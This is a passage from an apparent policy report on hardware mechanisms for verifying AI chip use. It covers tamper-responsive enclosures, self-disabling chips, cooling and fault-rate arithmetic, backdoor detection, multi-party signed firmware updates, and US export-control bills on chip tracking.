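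Radio signals can also reveal tampering. A transmitter inside the enclosure sends a signal that reflects off the walls and components in a characteristic pattern, and an object entering the enclosure changes that pattern. This method could suit air-cooled machines, because the walls could be made of metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for tools. The sensor would also detect changes to the foam. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype they cite has been tested only with metal probes, so it may not detect a thin plastic or glass tool.

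### Keys made from the enclosure

An enclosure can also protect a chip without a battery, if the chip depends on a key that exists only while the enclosure is intact. Engineers call the source of such a key a physically unclonable function (PUF). It uses small manufacturing differences that nobody can control or copy:

1. At the factory, a circuit measures the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall.
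2. It converts the measurements into a key, encrypts something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware, and erases the key.
3. Each time the accelerator starts, the circuit measures the mesh again, recreates the key and decrypts the firmware.
4. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the measurements no longer match. The circuit produces the wrong key and the firmware stays encrypted.

A PUF may miss a fast attack on a running chip because recreating the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds. An attacker might also read the key with a fine probe as it passes along the chip's wires. Designers could place those wires where nobody can reach them without destroying the mesh.

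A PUF is weaker still against an attacker who wants to use the chips rather than steal their secrets. If every chip runs the same firmware, the attacker needs only one decrypted copy to unlock them all, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the accelerator's tuned settings as well. If these differed from chip to chip, a leaked copy would be less useful, but the attacker might still obtain the manufacturer's tuning procedure.

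### Disabling the chip for good

Erasing a chip's keys stops it from signing claims, so its owner can no longer pass it off as compliant. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues made erasure the standard response to tampering and permanent disablement an option. But erasure alone leaves the arithmetic units working. Someone openly breaking the rules doesn't need signatures, so they could keep training with the chip unless it needed one of the erased keys to run.

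Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy the accelerator:

- Capacitors charge up during normal operation and send a damaging surge into critical parts of the chip. A manufacturer could add them without changing the die, so they are the best option for existing designs.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. The designer scatters thousands or millions of them through the chip and makes circuits such as the multipliers stop working when they close. This can't be added to a finished chip.
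- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, sits on the chip's surface until a small electrical pulse ignites it. The manufacturer could add it during packaging, but it brings safety hazards to the factory and the data centre.

The antifuse design would probably be the most thorough, although the interim report leaves open whether an automated ion-beam machine could repair the antifuses quickly. If it could, a state might restore thousands of disabled chips, whereas there is less doubt that burned chips would stay disabled.

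### What the top security rating covers

Similar enclosures have protected small security devices for decades, including those that banks use to store cryptographic keys. The US government rates such devices under a standard called FIPS 140. At level 4, the highest, a device must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. It must also withstand or respond to abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers can use to cause errors.

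In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. In 2001, Cambridge researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM device by exploiting its software without opening the enclosure, so the physical protection was little help.

One of these products is already the size of a server. *Private Machines*, a partner page from the software company HashiCorp, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as a level 4 server that keeps its data safe even from people with physical access. This is the vendor's description, but it suggests a large enclosure is possible. An AI server would give off much more heat, though, and need far faster connections.

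The rating shows that a device met a fixed set of requirements, but not what a government laboratory could do after years of practising on spare devices, or how much the thousandth break would cost. Outsiders can't easily estimate these things because IBM and Private Machines publish little about their defences, as is common in hardware security. The standard is also about protecting secrets, so a device can pass by erasing its keys even if its processor still works.

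In their 2024 report, Petrie and Aarne said it was unclear whether states could break the best enclosures. They now think states probably can, but they could not estimate the cost per device in either 2024 or 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists robust protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

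Better testing may not establish that an enclosure is secure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than software or a processor's logic. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but they can't prove that no future tool will defeat an enclosure.

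### Getting the heat out

The devices with level 4 ratings produce little heat compared with an accelerator. The interim report tests whether a solid metal enclosure could carry the heat of an H100-sized chip, using the standard formula for conduction:

temperature difference = (power ÷ area) × thickness ÷ conductivity

For 700 watts passing from an 820 mm² die through 2 cm of copper, which has a conductivity of 401 watts per metre per degree:

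(700 ÷ 0.00082) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 42.6 °C

The interim report gives the temperature difference between the die and the outside of the copper as 42 °C. With the outside at 20 °C, the die would be at about 62 °C, which a GPU can tolerate. But many liquid-cooled data centres use warmer water. If the outside were at 40 °C, the die would reach about 83 °C, which leaves little margin.

A B200 can draw 1,200 watts, but it has two large dies. If their combined area is about 1,600 mm², the same copper gives:

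(1,200 ÷ 0.0016) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 37 °C

So the newer chip would be slightly easier to cool this way, because it spreads its heat over nearly twice the area. That advantage may not last if chips draw more power. A chip of the same size that drew 2,000 watts would need a temperature difference of 62 °C.

These figures are rough. Copper also spreads heat sideways, which would lower them, while every joint between two surfaces would raise them. The sensor layer is a bigger problem than the copper, since a copper wall 2 mm thick would add only about 4 °C. Ordinary plastic conducts heat about 2,000 times worse than copper, so a mesh on a plastic film 0.1 mm thick would insulate the chip as much as 20 cm of copper. For the 700-watt chip, the film would add over 400 °C. A mesh between the chip and its cooler would need a backing that conducts heat much better.

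The designer could avoid this by putting the cooler inside the enclosure too, but the heat would then have to get out through the wall. The GPUs in an NVL72 rack can give off about 86 kilowatts, and removing that with water that warms by 10 °C takes about two litres a second. The pipes could pass through the wall, with a barrier inside them that lets water through but not tools. Alternatively, a closed loop of water inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe runs straight through. Air cooling needs larger openings, with foam or bends to keep tools out.

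### How large should the enclosure be?

A small enclosure exposes few accelerators when someone breaks into it, but it has to fit closely around a particular chip. A large enclosure is easier to build but harder to keep shut, because something inside will soon need repair.

Meta's Llama 3 run gives an idea of how soon. Meta had planned 47 of the run's 466 interruptions, and it traced 78% of the other 419, or about 327, to hardware faults. The rate was therefore:

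16,000 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 327 faults ≈ 2,640 GPU-days per fault

2,640 GPU-days ÷ 72 GPUs ≈ 37 days

A sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have a fault about every five weeks. The table applies the same rate to other sizes:

| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Average time between faults | Repair | Design time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 7 years | Replace the chip and its enclosure | Longest, since the chipmaker has to help |
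| Board (one GB200) | 2 | 3.6 years | Replace the board | Long, since it must fit that board |
| Server (one NVL72 tray) | 4 | 1.8 years | Replace the tray | Shorter, if it fits standard trays |
| Rack | 72 | 5 weeks | Use spares, or open it under supervision | Shorter still, if it fits standard racks |
| Data hall | 16,000 | 4 hours | Let staff in under supervision | Shortest, mostly building work and guards |

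This probably overstates the problem for sealed racks. Some of Meta's faults were in network equipment that could sit outside the enclosure, and a GPU that stops working often recovers after a reset. The failure rate also comes from H100 servers in 2024, and newer machines may be more or less reliable.

Spare accelerators would let a rack stay sealed for longer. Suppose a rack needs only 64 of its 72 GPUs, so it can lose eight before anyone has to open it. If every fault permanently disabled one GPU, someone would have to open the rack after about 350 days on average, when the ninth GPU failed, instead of after 37 days, when the first failed. If only one fault in ten were permanent, about 95% of racks could stay sealed for five years.

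So the share of faults that need a repair matters more than the total number. Petrie and Aarne list maintenance frequency as needing more investigation. To have spares, an owner who needs 64 GPUs has to buy 72, or 12.5% more, and that extra expense would probably take high-level political support. Spares are easier to use in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where chips pass data to their neighbours and one dead chip disrupts the route.

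Small enclosures are better for repair, and they also make it slower to attack many chips. Suppose a state wanted to unlock 16,000 GPUs, and a skilled team needed a week to break any one enclosure without triggering it. Fifty teams would need more than six years if each chip had its own enclosure, but only about five weeks if the chips were enclosed in 223 racks. A larger enclosure may also be no harder to break, because attackers have more surface in which to find a flaw.

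The best arrangement may be one enclosure inside another. Petrie considered the most common focused ion beams too coarse to edit current AI chips. But the LessWrong user jonathan h, who has posted job adverts for the enclosure company TamperSec, puts the limit of gallium beams at about 7 nanometres, fine enough to edit an H100. An outer enclosure around the board or server would make it harder to get the chip into a focused ion beam machine.

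### Guarding a room full of racks

Permanently sealing the largest boundaries is impractical, so the verifier has to control who goes in. MIRI's design encloses eight NVL72 racks (576 GPUs) in sheet metal, with doors for maintenance. At Meta's fault rate, someone would need to open the doors about every four and a half days. The design therefore depends on guards, cameras and unannounced inspections.

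The enclosure's main purpose is to stop hidden transmitters from bypassing the taps on the network cables. Metal walls weaken radio signals, jammers drown out what remains, and filters block signals in the power lines. Cooling water falls through open air into a tank, which breaks the path sound could take along the pipe. A glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up through the floor.

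The design allows a few kilobits of data to leak per second, which makes it much cheaper than a perfect barrier. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for all eight racks, or about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. Staff and destructive inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks could ruin tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

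This design exists only on paper, is based on three weeks of research, and assumes that a violator wants to avoid detection. An operator that no longer cared about being caught could send the guards away and keep all 576 GPUs in working order.

Companies may build some of this anyway to stop thieves from copying their models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed security measures for AI developers, calls for shielded racks and for entrances with two sets of doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. A verifier could reuse the walls and doors but couldn't rely on locks and alarms that the operator controls.

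### False triggers and mass disablement

If a self-destruct mechanism triggers by mistake, the owner loses an accelerator, or 72 of them if the enclosure covers a rack, whereas a false alarm from a tamper-evident seal takes only some of an inspector's time.

Suppose owners would accept losing 1% of their accelerators this way over five years. Each enclosure, whatever its size, could then average no more than one false trigger in about 500 years. To show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would have to run about 1,500 enclosures for a year without a false trigger. A company could afford that for chip-sized enclosures, but testing rack-sized enclosures would require 1,500 racks, which would hold 108,000 GPUs.

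Extra sensors make the target harder to meet. If each of ten sensors gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years and any one can trigger the response, the enclosure will destroy its contents by mistake about once a century. Requiring two sensors to go off together would prevent most of these accidents, but an attacker could then set off one without triggering the response.

Some causes would also affect many enclosures at once. GPUs run hot, which can shift a sensor's readings, and a cooling failure could heat a whole data hall in minutes. Batteries installed in the same month may run down around the same time. A shipment of accelerators left too long in a warehouse would destroy itself if losing battery power counts as tampering.

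A hostile state could cause such conditions on purpose by breaking into the controls of a rival's cooling system, or by cutting the power for long enough to drain the batteries. It would only have to set off the enclosures, not defeat them. Petrie and Aarne also warn that someone could plant a hidden weakness during design that disables accelerators in response to a signal or a timer. A mechanism meant to make an AI treaty safer would then give one side a way to destroy the other's data centres.

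The interim report requires resistance to this kind of attack but leaves the solution to the sensor designers. One precaution would be to let only a physical breach destroy the chip, never a network command. Another would be a milder response to ambiguous signs. Heat or a flat battery could erase the keys and stop the chip until an inspector examined it and loaded new ones, while a broken mesh would destroy it. The milder response gives an overt violator more time to work on an intact chip, so a designer has to decide whether theft or sabotage is the greater danger.

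False alarms cause a different problem for tamper evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on verification between rival states, argues that if malfunctions were common, a cheat could dismiss real tampering as one. If the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse. The draft recommends identifying the typical causes of false alarms before deployment and agreeing in advance how to investigate them. It also argues that full protection of unguarded hardware against a highly capable attacker is unlikely soon, so it assumes continuous monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards.

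### Who is building enclosures

TamperSec is one of a few groups that have started developing enclosures for AI hardware. Its job advert, which jonathan h posted, sought an engineer to design sensor layers and conductive traces. According to the advert, which includes no test results, the product prevents changes as small as a few nanometres to a chip.

Physical security lags behind other parts of verification. A status report by the engineering company Amodo rates physical security and audits as "not on track", according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid is preparing an 18-month test on two servers with eight H100s each. A government-funded research institute will attack the system, including by physical tampering. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if the attacks succeed.

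Sixteen GPUs are too few to show how an enclosure would work with the repairs and false alarms of a large data centre. But the test could begin to show how much work it takes a skilled team to break into the enclosure, a figure that neither the FIPS rating nor Petrie and Aarne could provide.

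## Who can trust the design, who holds the keys and who must cooperate

An enclosure that disables a chip when someone opens it also keeps the chip's buyer from looking inside. So the buyer has to trust that the sealed hardware contains only the agreed checks, with no hidden way to spy on the buyer's work or shut down the chip. Even if that is true when the chip is sold, whoever controls the updates can change the rules later.

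### Looking for a hidden function

Someone could plant a backdoor in the published design, in every chip that a factory makes from it, or in just a few chips.

If a designer publishes a chip's design, reviewers can look for backdoors in it, but a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary engineering choice. Aarne and Petrie give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard random number generator that the National Security Agency may have weakened on purpose. They suggest that rival states review a design together and make its designers justify every choice. If that isn't enough, the states could develop a new design together.

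A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. To check this, inspectors can pick chips at random, image their circuits and compare the images with the design. If every chip has the same backdoor, scanning one might be enough to find it. Inspecting a small secure processor this way is much easier than inspecting a whole accelerator. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its design is secret, so outsiders would have nothing to compare the images with.

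A backdoor in only a few chips is harder to catch. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on about one finished device in 1,000. If someone has altered *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 63% if 1,000 devices were altered, 95% if 3,000 were, and only 1% if ten were. Detailed imaging is expensive, so inspectors might image only part of the sample. If 1,000 devices were altered and inspectors imaged one in ten of those sampled, they would have only about a 10% chance of imaging an altered one.

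Sampling is better at finding a shutdown function than a spying one, because crippling a rival's data centres would take thousands of altered chips, while Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. They suggest assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker could not direct an altered one to a chosen target.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the rules on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user arranges after manufacture by loading a configuration file. Anyone can audit the file, and the chip's regular structure may make irregularities easier to spot. The owner can choose among many configurations that do the same job with differently arranged circuits, so a factory that wanted to sabotage the signature check would not know where on the chip the check would be. But FPGAs are slower and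 bulkier than purpose-built chips, so they are better suited to checking signatures than to encrypting terabytes of traffic.

Another option is to run the same instructions on three secure processors from different makers and use the result that at least two of them produce. A single bad processor could then neither approve a forbidden job nor block a permitted one.

Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, each of which supplies one processor. All data passes through both processors, and the device locks down if their outputs differ, so neither bloc could use its own processor to leak data unnoticed. However, either bloc could halt the device at will by making its processor give a wrong answer. The blocs would also need to protect the part that compares the outputs, perhaps by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might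 raise the overhead from 5% to 10%, which is more than they think operators would accept without high-level political backing.

Owners can also limit what a backdoor could do. A spying function needs a way to send data out, so Petrie and colleagues would let owners keep guaranteeable chips off the internet and review all the data that leaves them. A data diode, which carries data in only one direction, could let licences in while blocking outgoing data, although it would not work with licences that the chip has to request. These measures would not rule out a hidden shutdown function, which could run on a timer or respond to a signal hidden in a licence.

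Whether outsiders can use these methods depends mainly on whether they can supply the hardware that does the checking:

| Route | Open design | Scans of random chips | Reprogrammable logic | Several makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed firmware | Only if the chip's designer publishes the code | Little use while the chip's design is secret | No | No |
| Built-in secure processor | For the block, but usually not the circuits around it | For the block | Only if the chip's designer includes it | Possible with separate chiplets |
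| Power meter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each side can fit its own |
| New network card | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is fast enough | Yes, with data passing through both sides' processors |
| New management controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records from the host processor | For the logging software only | Little use while the processor's design is secret | No | No |

The power meter does best here because it is simple and separate from the chip. If two sides each fit a meter to the same cable, they can compare readings without trusting each other's equipment.

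### Updates that need several signatures

Someone can still change a chip's rules after it has been fully audited. On today's accelerators, the manufacturer holds this power because the chip accepts only firmware signed with the manufacturer's key. FlexHEG would divide this power among *n* parties and accept an update only if *k* of them had signed it.

Suppose that five parties hold keys and an update needs three signatures. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure as a short program:

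1. The secure processor computes a hash of the new firmware.
2. It looks at each signature in turn and ignores any from a signer who is not on its list of five.
3. It ignores a second signature from the same signer, so nobody can vote twice.
4. It uses the signer's public key to check that the signature matches the hash.
5. When it has counted three valid signatures, it accepts the update.

| What happens | Result |
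|---|---|
| One party refuses to sign | Any three of the other four can still approve the update |
| Two parties refuse | The other three must all agree |
| Three parties refuse | The update fails |
| One party loses its key | Any three of the other four can approve updates, including one that replaces the key |
| Three parties lose their keys | Nobody can ever update the chips again |
| A thief steals one key | The thief still needs two more signatures |

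Until someone replaces it, a lost key has the same effect as its holder refusing to sign any update. Because an update can change the list of signers, the other four parties can add a new key, and they should do so before anyone loses another. Suppose each party had a 5% chance of losing its key during the chips' lifetime and nobody replaced lost keys. The chance of losing at least three of the five would be about 0.1%. If every update needed all five signatures, one lost key would end updates, and the chance of that would be about 23%.

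The parties could set different thresholds for different changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures to replace the whole system than to adjust a number within agreed limits. States could also have different numbers of votes. A state that wanted to block updates alone would need *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which is three in this example. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

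They expect major powers to insist on a veto, so their basic design requires a small group of major states to all sign any new rules. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and the chips then lock unless their owners have installed a newer version. Without an expiry date, owners who disliked the new rules could keep the old ones.

But combining vetoes with expiry dates would let one state shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. If it had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, it would gain a huge advantage. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current rules when the states can't agree on new ones.

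Extensions also create a loophole, because all the states could sign stricter rules in public while a few secretly signed an extension of the old rules for their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

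Dividing the keys achieves little if one company holds a master key. Firmware on an existing Nvidia GPU could check for three of five signatures, but Nvidia could later sign a version without that check. To prevent this, the parties would need hardware whose permanent start-up code requires several signatures. A new secure processor, network card or management controller could be built with such code, but an update can't add it to a GPU that has already left the factory.

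### A minimum rule that nobody can withdraw

Petrie and colleagues also propose a limit on what the key holders can impose. Every chip would always accept a return to one permanently approved set of rules, such as a single cap on cluster size.

With a cap of 512 GPUs, a company with 16,000 could still run 31 separate clusters if talks broke down and the current rules expired. It could serve chatbots and run scientific simulations, but it couldn't use all its GPUs for one training run. Aarne and Petrie compare the minimum rule to a bill of rights and think it might persuade states to give up their vetoes.

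The cap would be hard to choose, since a high one would allow much of what the parties want to control and a low one would give owners little protection. The permanence is also a security problem, because if someone found a flaw in the minimum version, owners could keep going back to it and nobody could force them to install a fix. Aarne and Petrie think such a rule would be very hard to build into early versions of flexHEG.

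As a softer alternative to forced updates, Petrie and colleagues suggest that up-to-date chips could be designed not to work with outdated ones, or not to send them the most advanced models. They don't know whether this would be enough to get owners to keep their chips up to date.

### Replacing old cryptography

Firmware checks, licences, attestation reports, receipts and votes on new rules all depend on digital signatures. Because accelerators can stay in use for years, Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that future quantum computers could not break. They add that AI might speed up the development of such computers.

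Existing algorithms may also become less secure for other reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They named no algorithms, and said that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The statement does not show that any particular accelerator or flexHEG design is broken, but it is a reason to prefer designs whose algorithms can be replaced after sale.

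The replacement has to happen early. Once attackers can forge signatures, a chip can't distinguish a genuine update from a forged one.

The hardest part to replace is the algorithm that the permanent start-up code uses for the first signature check. Anyone who could forge that signature could load their own firmware beneath all the other software. A designer could require two signatures that use different algorithms, so an attacker would have to break both. Petrie and Aarne mention that the company zeroRISC is working on secure boot that resists quantum computers.

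| Route | What someone could change after sale | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed firmware | The licence check and the regulator's public key | The first signature check at start-up |
| Built-in secure processor | Algorithms that run as firmware | The first check and any dedicated cryptographic circuits |
| Embedded off-switches | Nothing | The licence check in every block |
| Power meter | The whole device | Nothing |
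| New network card | Key exchange by update, everything else by replacing the card | Encryption circuits, until someone replaces the card |
| New management controller | Most algorithms by update, everything by replacing the module | The first check, until someone replaces the module |
| Records from the host processor | The logging software's own signatures | Probably parts of the processor's start-up and attestation |

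Embedded off-switches are the most exposed, because each block's signature check is built from fixed circuits. Petrie anticipated the problem and proposed including some blocks that don't rely on signatures. Building post-quantum signatures into the blocks from the start would be difficult. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so licences for 10,000 blocks need about 640 kilobytes of signatures per chip. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, takes 2,420 bytes, which would bring the total to 24 megabytes. A bigger obstacle than storage is the much larger checking circuit each block would need. Signature size hardly matters for rule updates, since three ML-DSA signatures would add only about 7 kilobytes.

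An owner can easily swap an unprotected network card, but if the card is sealed in a tamper-responsive enclosure, opening the enclosure to replace it would destroy the accelerator. Designers who plan to seal the hardware therefore have a strong reason to put the cryptography in updatable firmware or on an FPGA, even if it runs more slowly there.

### Nvidia, China and kill switches

The public dispute has mostly been about mechanisms simpler than flexHEG. In 2025, US congressman Bill Foster, who had designed computer chips as a scientist, planned a bill that would have regulators track exported chips and would stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The second measure is close to Petrie's offline licensing.

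Lawmakers introduced the milder Chip Security Act that May. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the draft did not require kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also left more invasive controls, such as slowing chips down, for later study.

That summer, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. The United States had just lifted restrictions on the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with export rules. *Nvidia warns of disaster* reported the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied it.

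Software can estimate a chip's location, but that does not show that the H20 was secretly doing so. China still had no good way to confirm Nvidia's denial, because the H20's firmware and circuits are proprietary. Published designs and random scans could help settle such disputes, but only if the chip's maker allows them.

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued more broadly that a built-in control would help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also points out that GPUs are used in MRI machines and air-traffic systems. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, but not a permanent control in hardware.

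The argument about single points of failure is strong. If one stolen key or software flaw could disable every accelerator in a country, attackers would have good reason to look for it. Dividing the key among several parties makes theft harder but doesn't protect against a flaw that every chip shares. Petrie and colleagues accept that adding a secure processor gives attackers more to attack.

Other parts of Nvidia's case don't fit the proposals so well. The Clipper Chip was meant to let the government read private messages, whereas an operating licence only determines whether a chip can run. Petrie and colleagues intend flexHEG for powerful data-centre accelerators, not hospital scanners. They would also publish the design, so the control would not be secret. But a Chinese company that knows Washington can withhold its licences has much the same reason to worry as one that suspects a hidden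 switch.

The dispute over tracking is mainly about whether it is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that Nvidia itself had called software-based location checks technically feasible and that prototypes already worked on H100s. It also objected to the industry's demand for proof at global scale before the law takes effect, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

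Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could implement the measures. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Later that month, Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds. TechRadar reports that Nvidia will use the software to verify chips' identities and locations during inspections by the US export-control agency.

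That decision largely undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for companies that cooperate. It is consistent with Nvidia's position on kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence can't disable a GPU. But it fits less well with the company's earlier emphasis on consent, since a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips will no longer be free to decline the software.

### The Chip Security Act and related bills

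As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported on 4 December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In November, the Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

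The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures and gives the department up to a year to require one of them. Periodic on-site audits would count, so if the final text is similar, the department could carry out the law without changing the chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

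The bill's sponsors also want to sell American technology abroad. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, Huizenga's earlier version of the bill, began by declaring that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI. A tracking mechanism that foreign buyers could inspect would serve that aim better than one they had to take on trust.

The related bills control who can buy or rent chips rather than what the chips can prove. The AI Overwatch Act aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The version introduced in the House would also have given Congress 30 days to stop certain export licences, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment and would press allies to restrict its sale to China.

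The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the act would let the Commerce Department regulate the computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas instead of buying chips. Since 19 November, a separate Commerce rule has required licences for some chip shipments to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

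If sales of the best chips to China stop, the foreign buyers Nvidia most needs to reassure will be in other countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese companies will still have the H20s and other American chips they bought earlier.

### Whose help each route needs

| Route | Whose help is essential | Who else may have to help |
|---|---|---|
| Changed firmware | Chip designer | The chips' owners, who must install it |
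| Built-in secure processor or off-switches | Chip designer | The factory that makes the chip |
| Secure processor in memory | Memory maker | Chip designer, to fit the new memory |
| Power meter | The site's owner | Server builder, if every chip needs its own meter |
| New network card | Network card maker and the company that runs the network | Chip designer, to pair the card with the GPU |
| Taps or a gateway on the network | The site's owner | Nvidia, for monitoring NVLink |
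| New management controller | Controller maker and the server's operator | Server builder, to adapt it, and chip designer, to pair it with the GPUs |
| Records from the host processor | The operator, who must turn on confidential computing | Processor and GPU designers, for fixes and new features |

An enclosure around a single chip needs the chip designer's help, while one around a server mainly needs the server builder's. The site's owner could enclose a whole room without help from either.

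Some firmware changes can be made without the main chip designer. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the parts on an accelerator board, and each could change the firmware of its own part. They consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify. But they expect changes to parts that affect performance, such as network cards and memory, to need much closer collaboration than changes to a management controller, because a mistake could slow the whole cluster.

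Relying on chip designers has an advantage for a government that can regulate them. Nvidia makes most of the accelerators that Western companies buy, so one US law could cover a large share of new chips. An agreement with China would also need the help of Chinese designers such as Huawei, and each side would have to trust chips the other side's companies designed.

A power meter or network tap can work with any company's chips, but only while the site owner allows it. The owner, who may well be the party under suspicion, could withdraw permission at any time, although the verifier would notice.

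The largest cloud companies can each have several of these roles. Google designs its own TPUs and security chips, builds servers around them and trains its own models on those servers. A verifier that wanted to check Google using a secure processor inside its TPUs would have to ask Google to build that processor.

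## The routes compared on four tasks

A route that solves one problem can be useless for another. A customs officer looking for smuggled GPUs needs to know where each chip is, while a regulator enforcing a cap on training needs to know how much computing a company has done. Two rival states need evidence that each can believe without trusting the other's companies.

The table rates each route as if its designers had finished it and protected it against tampering as well as they could. "Alone" means the route could do the job without the others, "helps" means it would need at least one of them, and "fails" means it would add little or nothing.

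| Route | Finding diverted chips | Proving a run stayed under a cap | Preventing large clusters | Treaty, covert violation | Treaty, overt violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed firmware | Alone, for registered chips | Helps | Helps | Fails for chips a state makes itself | Delays a state that imports its chips |
| Built-in secure processor | Alone, for new chips | Alone, with reliable counters | Alone, for fast clusters | Helps | Delays it for longer |
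| Power meter | Fails | Helps | Helps | Helps | Fails |
| Network cards and taps | Fails | Alone, for runs well below the cap | Alone, for fast clusters, if paired with the GPUs | Helps | Fails, unless sealed and paired |
| Management controller | Fails | Helps | Helps | Helps | Fails, unless sealed and paired |
| Records from the host processor | Helps | Alone, against most companies | Helps | Helps | Fails |
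| Inspections | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Fails |

### Finding diverted chips

The best tool here is a location check tied to an operating licence. The check would show which chips had gone missing, though not where they had gone, and those chips would stop working when their licences ran out. A secure processor built into new chips could do the same and protect the keys better.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence provides the location check without the licence, and on only a small share of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. About 100,000 GPUs use Nvidia's software, or roughly 0.5% of that total. Many of the others are in the United States or come from other makers, but the gap is still very large. A location check also doesn't help with chips that nobody has registered. Epoch traced 15.7 million of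 the chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Power meters, network cards and management controllers fail at this task because a smuggler can take the GPU and leave those parts behind. Host records help a little because an inspector can use them to confirm that a server contains the registered chip rather than a replica.

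### Rented chips that never move

Even a perfect location check would not detect Chinese companies remotely renting chips they can't buy. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a customer in a restricted country logging in to rent an American chip that sits legally in an overseas data centre. The chip would pass every location check because it is somewhere it is allowed to be.

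Renting computing power to China became a large business. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of advanced American chips as data centres there began offering it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, had earlier advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

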